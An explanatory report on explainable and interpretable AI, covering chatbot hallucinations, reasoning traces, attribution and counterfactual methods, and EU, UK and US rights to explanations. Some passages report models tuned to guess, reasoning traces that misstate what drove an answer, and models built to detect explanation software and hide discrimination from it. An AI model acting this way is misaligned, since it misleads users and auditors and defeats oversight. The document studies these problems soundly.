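# Explainable, Interpretable and Human-Centred AI: Do Explanations Improve AI Outputs and Protect Consumers?

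## What the three fields aim to do for people who use AI

Explainable AI, interpretable AI and human-centred AI are three overlapping fields of research and design that aim to make the output of AI systems more reliable and less risky for the people who use it. Explainable AI methods give people reasons for an output, often after the system has produced it. Interpretable AI covers systems whose outputs a person can trace to their sources, inputs or the system's internal workings. In human-centred AI, designers build and test a system around what its users need, understand and can control. The fields took shape in the 2010s around programs that score, classify and predict, such as those that assess loan applications. Since about 2022, much of the work has moved to chatbots, which run on large language models and answer questions in fluent text on almost any subject.

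A simple consumer question can illustrate how the three fields differ. Researchers at Microsoft asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, how to get to the McDonald's at Seattle–Tacoma airport. GPT-4 answered that the restaurant was in the central terminal near gate C2 and gave its opening hours, but the restaurant was at the B gates. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a review of the market for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, cites the exchange as an example of a basic factual error.

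Explainable AI would add a reason to that answer, such as that the airport's directory lists the restaurant in the central terminal. Interpretable AI would make the answer traceable by giving the traveller a link to the directory page the system had retrieved, or by giving a specialist a measurement of which parts of the model pushed it towards "C2". A human-centred designer would think first about a person in a hurry with a phone in one hand, and might put the terminal map beside the answer so that the traveller could check it at a glance. None of these additions guarantees the right gate, because the reason could be as false as the answer, the directory page could be out of date, and the traveller might never look at the map.

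### Where the fields came from

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to popularise the phrase "explainable AI" through a programme of that name, which it announced in 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks had become very accurate at tasks such as recognising objects in images, but analysts could not see why a network had made a particular recommendation. DARPA wanted techniques that kept the accuracy and added explanations. It also funded work on the psychology of explanation and asked its research teams to measure whether explanations helped people do a task, so helping users was part of the field's purpose from early on. But in 2017 the researchers Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg complained that their colleagues were mostly building explanations that suited other AI researchers.

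In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against explaining opaque models at all. Suppose someone uses a simple model to explain a complicated one. If the two agreed in every case, nobody would need the complicated one. If they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong in those cases, and the person who relies on it cannot tell which cases they are. Rudin recommends using models that are simple enough to inspect, such as a short list of rules, a scoring sheet or a decision tree. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, points out that developers can have a decision tree print the sequence of decisions behind each prediction, while a deep neural network gives little indication of how it reached its result.

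Rudin disputed the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. She argued that the gap is often small or absent for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records or medical histories. This argument does not extend to chatbots, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. Her objection to explanations does apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's explanation of its answer is also a short description of a very complicated calculation.

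Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, set out the best-known framework for human-centred AI in a 2020 article and a 2022 book. He treated human control and automation as separate dimensions and argued that designers should aim for a high level of both. Engineers had long placed the two at opposite ends of a single scale, so that more of one meant less of the other. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview, chooses when to shoot and can override the settings. On this view, a good preview before the system acts often helps a user more than an explanation afterwards.

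Writers use these terms inconsistently. Many treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, whereas Rudin uses them for rival approaches. IBM uses "explainable AI" very broadly, to include testing prediction accuracy, tracking each stage that leads to an output, and training staff to understand the system, according to the trade article *The Next AI Imperative*. The meaning of "interpretability" has also shifted. Rudin used it for models that are simple by design, but people who study language models now usually use it for the attempt to work out, by measurement, what a very large and complex network is doing inside.

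### How a language model produces text, and why some of it is false

Before training a language model, developers break a large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers in its fixed calculations, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that came next in the text. In the process, the model learns which tokens affect the meaning of others. The Competition and Markets Authority used the example of a sentence about swimming across a river to the other bank, in which "swam" and "river" show that "bank" means the side of the river.

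To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | question) = P(x₁ | question) × P(x₂ | question, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | question, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents truth. True statements often score well because the training text contains many of them, but "near gate C2" can score well just because phrases like it often follow "in the central terminal". This can produce a hallucination, which is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model.

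The second half of that definition matters for consumers who ask a chatbot to summarise something. When asked to summarise medical notes, GPT-4 appeared to invent a body mass index, although the notes did not give the patient's weight. A reader who has the notes can catch this, but an error in an open-ended answer, like the airport one, is harder to catch because there is no reference text to compare it with.

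The Competition and Markets Authority listed several causes, drawing on a survey of the research. A model can learn accidental correlations in its training data. It can blend facts from similar examples, which may be how it places a real restaurant at a real but wrong gate. It can become less reliable in a long conversation, because the conversation is part of its input and may look less and less like the text it was trained on. It can also rely on what it learned in training instead of a document the user just supplied.

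Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that incentives in testing add to the problem. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Taking off points for wrong answers would lower the average score for guessing.

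### Fetched documents and written-out reasoning

Two techniques directly affect whether a consumer can check an answer. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system uses the question to search a collection of documents, which may be a company's help pages or the whole web. It then places the passages it finds in the model's input with the question, and the model generates an answer from both. Many products include links to the passages. The model is unchanged and still predicts tokens, but its input may now contain the right gate number.

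The technique can fail at either step. The search may return the wrong page or an old one. Even if it returns the right page, the model may still give the gate number it learned in training, with a link to the page underneath. The user can't see this second kind of error until they open the link.

The other technique is chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, also called a reasoning trace. Suppose a coat is priced at £80, with 25% off and then a further £10 off at the till. A model that answers immediately has to produce "£50" in a single round of calculation. If it first writes "25% off £80 is £60", it can use the £60 when predicting the next tokens and only has to subtract £10. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that worked examples in the prompt raised the score of the company's PaLM model on school maths problems from about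 18% to about 57%. Developers have since trained models to write long traces without such prompting.

Models answer maths problems better when they write out their reasoning steps, but this gain does not show that the steps list everything that influenced the answer. A reasoning trace can omit the deciding factor even when the answer is right, yet it looks like an explanation and people readily take it for one.

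Most consumers do not see the trace. Many products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of the trace. OpenAI adopted this design with its o1 model in September 2024, and Anthropic and Google later adopted it for some of their models. The trace may not accurately reflect the calculation that produced the answer, and summarizing it may introduce further errors.

### The consumer case for explanations

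The UK's Competition and Markets Authority made an early and fairly complete case that showing sources and reasoning could protect consumers. It started with overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. In September 2023 it cited a Deloitte survey in which 26% of people in the UK had used generative AI. Of those users, 43% wrongly assumed that it always produced factually correct output, compared with 19% of all respondents. The authority could not say whether using generative AI made people trust it more or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to use it.

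The authority thought warnings might not be enough. It listed known causes of overreliance, including people's tendency to defer to automated advice, welcome what confirms their beliefs, and mistake a confident tone for sound content. The list also includes overestimating explanations, so explanations may not cure overreliance. The authority also cited OpenAI's observation that models can become more dangerous as they become more truthful, because users who meet fewer errors stop looking for them.

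The Competition and Markets Authority identified two risks from this. Consumers might ignore the warnings and buy goods or services that a chatbot had described wrongly, or they might see obvious falsehoods, lose confidence, and miss out on the technology's benefits. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells digital content to a UK consumer must make sure that the content is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, whoever built the model behind it. Providing an explanation does not excuse a failure to meet this duty. Duties to explain automated decisions fall under separate law.

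The authority first discussed technical remedies that use sources. A customer-service chatbot could draw on a company's approved material. For open-ended questions, developers had trained models to cite or quote web pages, as with OpenAI's WebGPT and Google DeepMind's GopherCite, and Bing's chatbot attached search results to its answers. The authority then discussed remedies that target the model's reasoning. Google had improved a medical model partly by having it refine its own answers in two steps, and OpenAI had improved results in mathematics by rewarding each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

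The Competition and Markets Authority added that it was unclear whether the reasoning methods would carry over to other subjects or how robust they were. A footnote to that caveat cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful chain-of-thought explanations. The paper examined whether a model's written explanation agrees with the process that produced its answer, which the body of the review does not discuss. The review does say that reasoning methods may help models to be "faithful and factual", but by "faithful" the authority meant that an output agrees with the user's prompt and sources.

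The Competition and Markets Authority's follow-up, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), came seven months later. By then ChatGPT could search the live web and link to its sources, and Google's Gemini had a button for checking a response. Evidence on whether hallucinations were declining was mixed. The authority thought it unlikely that anyone could prevent them altogether, but it thought the harm from them could fall greatly if people better understood how models arrive at outputs and could double-check those outputs.

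That hypothesis is reasonable, but the authority offered no experiment to support it. Developers had also told it that consumers over-relied on outputs even when the product carried a disclaimer, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The authority called for more research on what users understand. Both documents predate the sale of models that write long reasoning traces, but most advocates of explanation still rely on their central proposal, that understanding plus a means of checking will protect people. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, has told policymakers, more boldly, that explainability "empowers consumers and regulators" by narrowing the gap between experts and the public.

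### Three goals that can come apart

Such claims conflate three things an explanation might do. It might make the output more accurate, as writing out the steps does for arithmetic. It might correctly describe what produced the output. It might also help the user make a better decision. Researchers measure each of these differently, and achieving one does not ensure the others.

Accuracy is the simplest goal to test because it only requires comparing answers with the facts. For the second goal, researchers distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out for language systems in 2020. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, while a plausible one convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

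Suppose the model in the airport example had consulted no documents and produced "C2" because the phrase resembled many others in its training text. If it then added that the airport's directory lists the restaurant there, most travellers would find the explanation convincing even though the answer didn't come from the directory. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. It would also be post-hoc, meaning that it came after the answer was fixed. Post-hoc explanations carry this risk because nothing in how they arise ties them to the original calculation. Now suppose the product had instead displayed the note "This gate number resembles phrases common in the training text; no source was consulted." That note would be faithful, and although it would persuade hardly anyone that the restaurant is at C2, it would be much more useful to a traveller about to walk to the wrong gates.

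Faithfulness is not enough for the user either. A complete printout of the model's weights and arithmetic would be a perfectly faithful record of how it produced "C2", but no traveller could use it. A link to the correct airport map could help the traveller catch the mistake, even if the model had never used that map and the link was therefore a poor account of how it reached its answer.

The third goal is for people to accept an AI system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning products, describes an ideal setting in which users learn how far they can trust a system and when they need to verify its results.

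A more accurate chatbot can leave its users worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a wary user catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. The developer then adds retrieval and links to sources, and the errors fall to 6 in 100. If the links reassure the user enough to stop checking, all 6 get through. If the user instead opens the links and catches 4 of the errors, only 2 get through, which cuts the original harm by more than half. The outcome depends on people's habits as much as on the model, so the only way to find out is to run experiments with users. Those experiments also have to count the correct answers that users reject, because someone who rejects everything a chatbot produces will never accept an error but will get no use out of it.

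## Explaining a single automated decision: methods, proofs and legal duties

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified only as CK in court, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what a company must tell people about an automated decision. Unlike the traveller in the airport example, who could have checked the chatbot's answer against a map, CK had nothing to check her score against, so she depended on whatever explanation the company chose to give.

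Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that had assessed CK, disclosed a score to her and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to this information, she had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts. The explanation was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not reflect how the company had actually assessed her.

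It had taken CK years to get that far. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic, and the company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. A federal court ruled against it in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so, saying the company had already explained enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the council's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what a proper explanation would contain. The expert asked for the personal data behind each factor, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also asked for a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

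### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Lawyers had argued since 2016 over whether this includes a right to an explanation of the individual decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that it does. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language. The court reasoned that this right is meant to help people use their other GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and give their view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for the decision.

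The Court held that a company cannot just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must still explain the calculation, however complex. People must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used those data. For a credit profile, the judges thought a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

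The expert had asked for enough information to let CK recompute her score. The judgment gives her an explanation that is easier to read than that information but harder to check. The Vienna court had warned that companies could supply false explanations if nobody could verify them, and it asked whether the right to an explanation includes a right to verify it. The Court replied that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under another part of the same article, but it gave them no direct way to check that a company's account of its own procedure is true.

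A trade secret can limit what the person sees, but the company does not decide by how much. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR.

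An authority that holds the formula could test whether the company's explanation is faithful, which CK could not do. In Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), lawyers question whether authorities and courts have the technical expertise for this, and find it unclear how far using black-box models will make compliance harder. Further cases may settle the point, such as the campaign group noyb's complaint to the Swedish authority about a request to Swedbank for information on how it calculates mortgage rates.

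### Dividing a score among its causes

The Court did not prescribe a technique. Computer scientists mostly offer either a feature attribution, which gives a number for how much each input contributed to one output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Both can be illustrated with an invented lender whose model uses only income and arrears and accepts anyone who scores 45 or more.

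| | Arrears | No arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 30 | 80 |
| Lower income | 50 | 50 |

Half of all applicants have the higher income, one in five has arrears, and the two are unrelated. One applicant with the higher income and arrears scores 30, so the lender turns her down.

The best-known attribution method is based on the economist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built a widely used tool called SHAP, which applies his method to a model's inputs instead of players. The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants, adds the facts about this applicant one at a time, and records how the expected score changes. The expected score is 60 when nothing is known about her. It is 70 when only her income is known, because four-fifths of higher earners score 80 and the other fifth score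 30. It is 40 when only her arrears are known, and 30 when both facts are known.

The order in which the facts come out affects how much each one seems to matter, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For input i out of a set N of n inputs, it is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score when one knows only the inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half:

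Income: ½ × (70 − 60) + ½ × (30 − 40) = 5 − 5 = 0

Arrears: ½ × (40 − 60) + ½ × (30 − 70) = −10 − 20 = −30

The two values add up to the gap between the average score of 60 and her score of 30, as Shapley's conditions require. But income's value is zero, which suggests it played no part in the refusal, even though it raised the expected score by 10 when it came first and lowered it by 10 when it came after the arrears. An input with a value of zero may therefore have changed the score a good deal, although Shapley's conditions also give zero to any input that never changes it. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of known and unknown facts, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

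LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simpler model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original record most heavily. This simpler model is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and its weights are the explanation.

The result depends on which records count as close to the applicant's. If all four cells of the lender's table count equally, the best-fitting sum gives +5 points for the higher income and −25 for arrears. If the fit uses only her own record and the two that differ from it in one respect, it gives −20 for the higher income and −50 for arrears. So for the same model and applicant, income appears to help her, hurt her or make no difference, depending on the method and its settings.

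### Asking what would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid having to divide a score among the inputs. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 to explain decisions without describing the model's internal workings. The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's record x that would reverse the decision. For the invented lender, it finds a record x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while keeping f(x′) ≥ 45, where f is the model's score. One resulting explanation would be, "If you had had no arrears, you would have scored 80 and we would have accepted you."

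Another counterfactual is equally true: "If your income had been lower, you would have scored 50 and we would have accepted you." She can learn from the statement about arrears what to fix before she applies again. The statement about income is useless as advice, but it gives her much better grounds for a challenge because it reveals a rule that few lenders would want to defend in public. A lender that can choose which statement to send has an obvious reason to prefer the one about arrears.

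The choice of distance matters too, because someone has to decide whether a year without arrears is a bigger change than £5,000 of income. The software may also suggest impossible changes, such as becoming younger, unless the developer excludes them. A counterfactual describes the model on the day of the decision, so an applicant who spends a year clearing her arrears may be assessed by a different model when she reapplies.

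### What the proofs rule out

Suppose a rival lender ignores income. Its model gives 30 to everyone with arrears and 67.5 to everyone else. The average score is still 60, the applicant still scores 30, and the Shapley values are still 0 for income and −30 for arrears. A lower income would have reversed the original lender's decision but would have no effect on this lender's. An applicant who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether a lower income would have changed the decision.

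*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a much more general result. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. "Complete" means that the values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and "linear" means that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. For any attribution value an input could receive, and any way the output could respond to moderate changes in that input, a rich enough family of models contains one that combines the two. A person who has only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess at random whether raising the input would raise the score.

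This result shows that a model can behave this way, but it does not show that the models lenders use do. For a well-behaved model, the attribution may be a fair guide, but a refused applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether the model is well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, once someone has a definite question, running the model again on changed inputs can answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods. Searching for a counterfactual is a version of that approach.

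The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns complex functions made of many straight pieces, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The paper also shows that attributions can work if they give numbers to groups of inputs. For the refused applicant, one could report +10 for income alone, −20 for arrears alone and a further −20 for the combination. These also add up to −30, but now she can see that the combination counted against her.

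Another problem is that, when inputs are correlated, the main reason given for a refusal can change even though nothing about the applicant has. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose that income and bank balance rise and fall together, so that two models can be equally accurate while one relies more on income and the other more on the balance. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the balance first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking therefore cannot be both faithful and stable, though a ranking that allows ties avoids the contradiction.

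How misleading the ranking is depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees built one after another, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other, although the formula needed a correction to fit experiments. Lasso, a technique that drops redundant inputs, can give all the credit to one of the pair. In random forests, which average over many separately built trees, the imbalance shrinks as developers add trees. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give two identical applicants different main reasons, and both reasons could accurately reflect the model in use at the time.

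Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular attribution methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and even about whether an input counted for or against the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements at work. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve them and tended to rely on a favourite method or a rule of thumb.

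### Models built to mislead the explanation

A company can also build a model so that explanation software gives misleading results. LIME and the common general-purpose version of SHAP run the model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such records. They used it to send real people's records to a model that discriminated by race or gender, and artificial ones to a harmless model. In a test with German credit data, gender alone determined the decisions on real applicants, but the explanations often pointed to harmless inputs. The method worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

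Counterfactuals can be manipulated too. In 2021 Slack and others trained models that seemed, when tested with a counterfactual search, to offer two groups equally easy routes to approval. When they slightly altered an applicant's record, the same search found a much easier route for one of the groups.

These experiments show what a dishonest developer could do, but not how common this is. They matter because the party that writes the explanation is usually the one with a reason to hide something. In the German test, an auditor who compared the decisions for real men and women would have seen the discrimination without any explanation software.

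### Whether a simpler model avoids the problem

Cynthia Rudin's answer to such difficulties is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. The invented lender's model is already that simple. Its whole table could be written as a decision tree with two questions, whether the applicant has the higher income and, if so, whether she has arrears. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is not a problem here, because nobody has to reduce the model to one number per input. A scorecard that adds or deducts fixed points for each fact is easier still to understand. Each fact changes the score by the same amount whatever order the facts are considered in, so contributions cannot cancel out as they did for income.

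Explanations from simple models can still be unstable. Two short rule lists can be equally accurate but use different inputs, so a retrained list may refuse the same person for a different reason. A 60-line scorecard can be inspected, but sending an applicant all 60 lines might be the kind of detailed description that the Court of Justice found insufficient. A simple rule can also depend on an opaque input, as when a phone operator refuses everyone whose score from a credit-assessment company is below a certain number.

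Some models are a compromise between a rule list and an opaque network. The networks in *Sum-of-Parts* predict by adding up the contributions of groups of inputs, so those contributions are part of the calculation rather than estimated afterwards. An applicant could learn how much a group of facts counted, but not how the network used the individual facts within it.

In CK's case, "equal weighting" was about as simple as a scoring rule can be, but the Vienna court had reason to doubt that it was the rule behind the refusal. A simple model makes an honest explanation easy to write, but with any model, someone still has to check that the company is describing the one it used. Companies may also resist simple models for commercial reasons, because disclosing a short rule list reveals the whole product, while a single counterfactual reveals very little.

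### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, so a company might avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it draws strongly on it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, goes further. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* contrasts the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with the AI Act, which covers the role of an AI system in a decision-making procedure.

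The right is in Article 86 of the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and that month's amendments to the Act did not change the article's wording. Anyone affected by a decision may ask for an explanation if the organisation using the AI system based the decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness, recruiting staff and admitting students. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water and electricity.

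The organisation must explain clearly and meaningfully the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU or national law may make exceptions. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone the GDPR protects must rely on that law first. A contributor to AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical impact. It probably adds most where a person makes the decision after consulting an AI system's output.

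The right under Article 86 formally applies already, but nobody can use it yet. The AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from listed exceptions. One of them is the set of rules that defines high-risk systems, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The European Commission explained this when it proposed a delay, in a presentation that became the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The proposal had a flexible date and the final law has a fixed one, but the same reasoning holds.

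The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a bank still using an unchanged scoring system from 2027 in 2029 would not owe its customers an Article 86 explanation, although it would still have its GDPR duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

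BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants the EU to strengthen the right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks for official guidelines under which organisations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. An organisation that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. Consumers who learned of a possible breach from an explanation could complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. BEUC also argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should guide the reading of Article 86, because both rights exist to help people use their other rights.

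BEUC's request for unprompted explanations goes beyond Article 86, which gives people a right to obtain an explanation. Guidelines can interpret this right but can't easily turn it into a duty to send everyone an explanation, and BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines fall short. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers find out whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation and human oversight. An attribution or counterfactual for one applicant can't show this, because detecting bias requires comparing many decisions and assessing oversight requires information about the organisation.

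### Credit refusals in the United States and consumer law in the UK

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to state the specific, principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

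The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in guidance titled *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). It stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on the agency's sample form if the reason did not fit. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the agency's example of a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to name details such as the type of shop or goods. The agency now marks the circular's page as archived.

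*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional, reports that the agency issued a new circular on 5 May 2026. According to the article, lenders that use complex algorithms remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. The duty stayed in the Act and Regulation B throughout these changes, and withdrawing a circular cannot repeal either.

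UK consumer law instead governs how a business treats its customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 review made an early case for showing sources and reasoning. Its later paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks such as comparing offers, paying for goods or handling refunds. The authority holds that consumer law applies in the same way whether people or AI systems make the decisions. A business may not mislead, manipulate or unduly pressure its customers, and it remains responsible when an agent does so on its behalf.

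The authority warns that opaque decisions make it harder for consumers to understand an unfair outcome, challenge it or get redress. It advises businesses to train agents to respect consumer rights, to monitor errors and complaints under human oversight, and to fix problems quickly. It also expects them to be open about a system's strengths and limitations. None of this gives customers a right to an explanation of an individual decision. But a customer misled by an agent can have a case without knowing how the agent works, because the legal test is the effect on the customer.

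### Which explanation would satisfy which duty

The refused applicant at the invented lender would get different letters under these laws. An American lender that ranked its reasons by Shapley value would name arrears and leave out income. If it used the narrow version of LIME, it would name both. Regulation B requires the principal factors the lender actually considered or scored. Income was one of the two facts the model scored, and changing it alone would have reversed the decision, so a notice that left it out would be hard to defend. Attribution suits this duty in form because it produces a short ranked list, but the lender should check the list by rerunning the model without each factor in turn.

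Under the GDPR, a counterfactual most closely matches what the Court suggested. "With no arrears you would have scored 80" is concise, intelligible and true. But on its own it doesn't tell the applicant that this lender marks down arrears only for higher earners, which is the principle that makes the decision contestable. The lender could state that principle in one sentence, so the simple model meets the duty best here. A lender whose model has hundreds of interacting inputs could not be so brief, but it might combine several counterfactuals, including some that the applicant could not act on, with a list of the data it used. The lawyers at Data Protection Report found it an open question whether courts will accept that for a black-box model.

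Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, which none of the mathematical methods produces. Suppose a clerk refused the applicant because her score was below 45, without considering anything else. The score alone then determined the decision, and the applicant would need to know this to complain that nobody had exercised judgment. Only the organisation can tell her, from its own records of how staff use the scores.

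### Whether these rights reach a chatbot's answer

A traveller who gets the wrong gate number from a chatbot has none of these rights to an explanation. The GDPR and Article 86 both require a decision about the person with legal or similarly serious effects, which a gate number is not, and American credit notices cover only credit. Under the AI Act, companies may have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that began on 2 August 2026 according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. The traveller would then know that the answer came from an AI system, but not why the answer was gate C2. UK consumer law could help if a business's chatbot misled a customer about a purchase, but it gives no right to reasons either.

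The position changes when a company uses the same technology to make a decision about a person. If an AI customer-service agent refuses a refund without human involvement, the decision is fully automated but may be too minor to trigger the GDPR right. If a bank in the EU lets a language model refuse a loan, the decision is plainly serious enough, and the bank must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. The model could write fluent reasons for the bank to pass on, but they would meet the legal duty only if they were faithful to how the model made the decision, and the bank could not establish that by reading them.

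## Controlled tests of whether a cited source shaped the answer

Users have to take a chatbot's written reasons on trust, but they can open a link and read the cited page. Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the statement, and citation faithfulness means that the model used the source to produce it. A link can mislead by failing on either, and a correct citation may still be unfaithful. A reader can check correctness by reading the page, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment in which someone changes what the model reads and observes the effect on the answer or its citations.

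### Three ways to attach a source

Many systems attach sources while writing. The software puts numbered passages into the model's input, and the model generates the numbers along with the text. Other systems select passages first and then generate each sentence from them. A system can also write the whole answer from memory and then attach the passage that most closely matches each sentence. Such a citation can't be faithful, because the model didn't have the passage when it wrote the sentence.

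Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* that the dominant approaches in commercial products such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search are citing while writing and selecting passages before writing.

Work on the early citing models WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) relied on commercial search engines, closed models and human judges. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues at Princeton University pointed out that this made the results hard for outsiders to reproduce, so they built ALCE, a public benchmark that scores citations automatically.

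They used it to compare two of the three methods on factual questions. When ChatGPT cited Wikipedia passages while writing, the passages fully supported about 74% of its sentences. When software attached passages after ChatGPT had answered from memory, that figure fell to 27%, although the answers were almost as accurate. Many of the sentences written from memory were true but did not resemble any passage the software could find.

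### Scoring whether the sources support the answer

ALCE uses a second model to judge whether one text implies another. Let C be the set of passages cited for a sentence s, and let φ(text, s) be 1 if the judge finds that the text implies s and 0 if not. The two scores are:

Citation recall of s = 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

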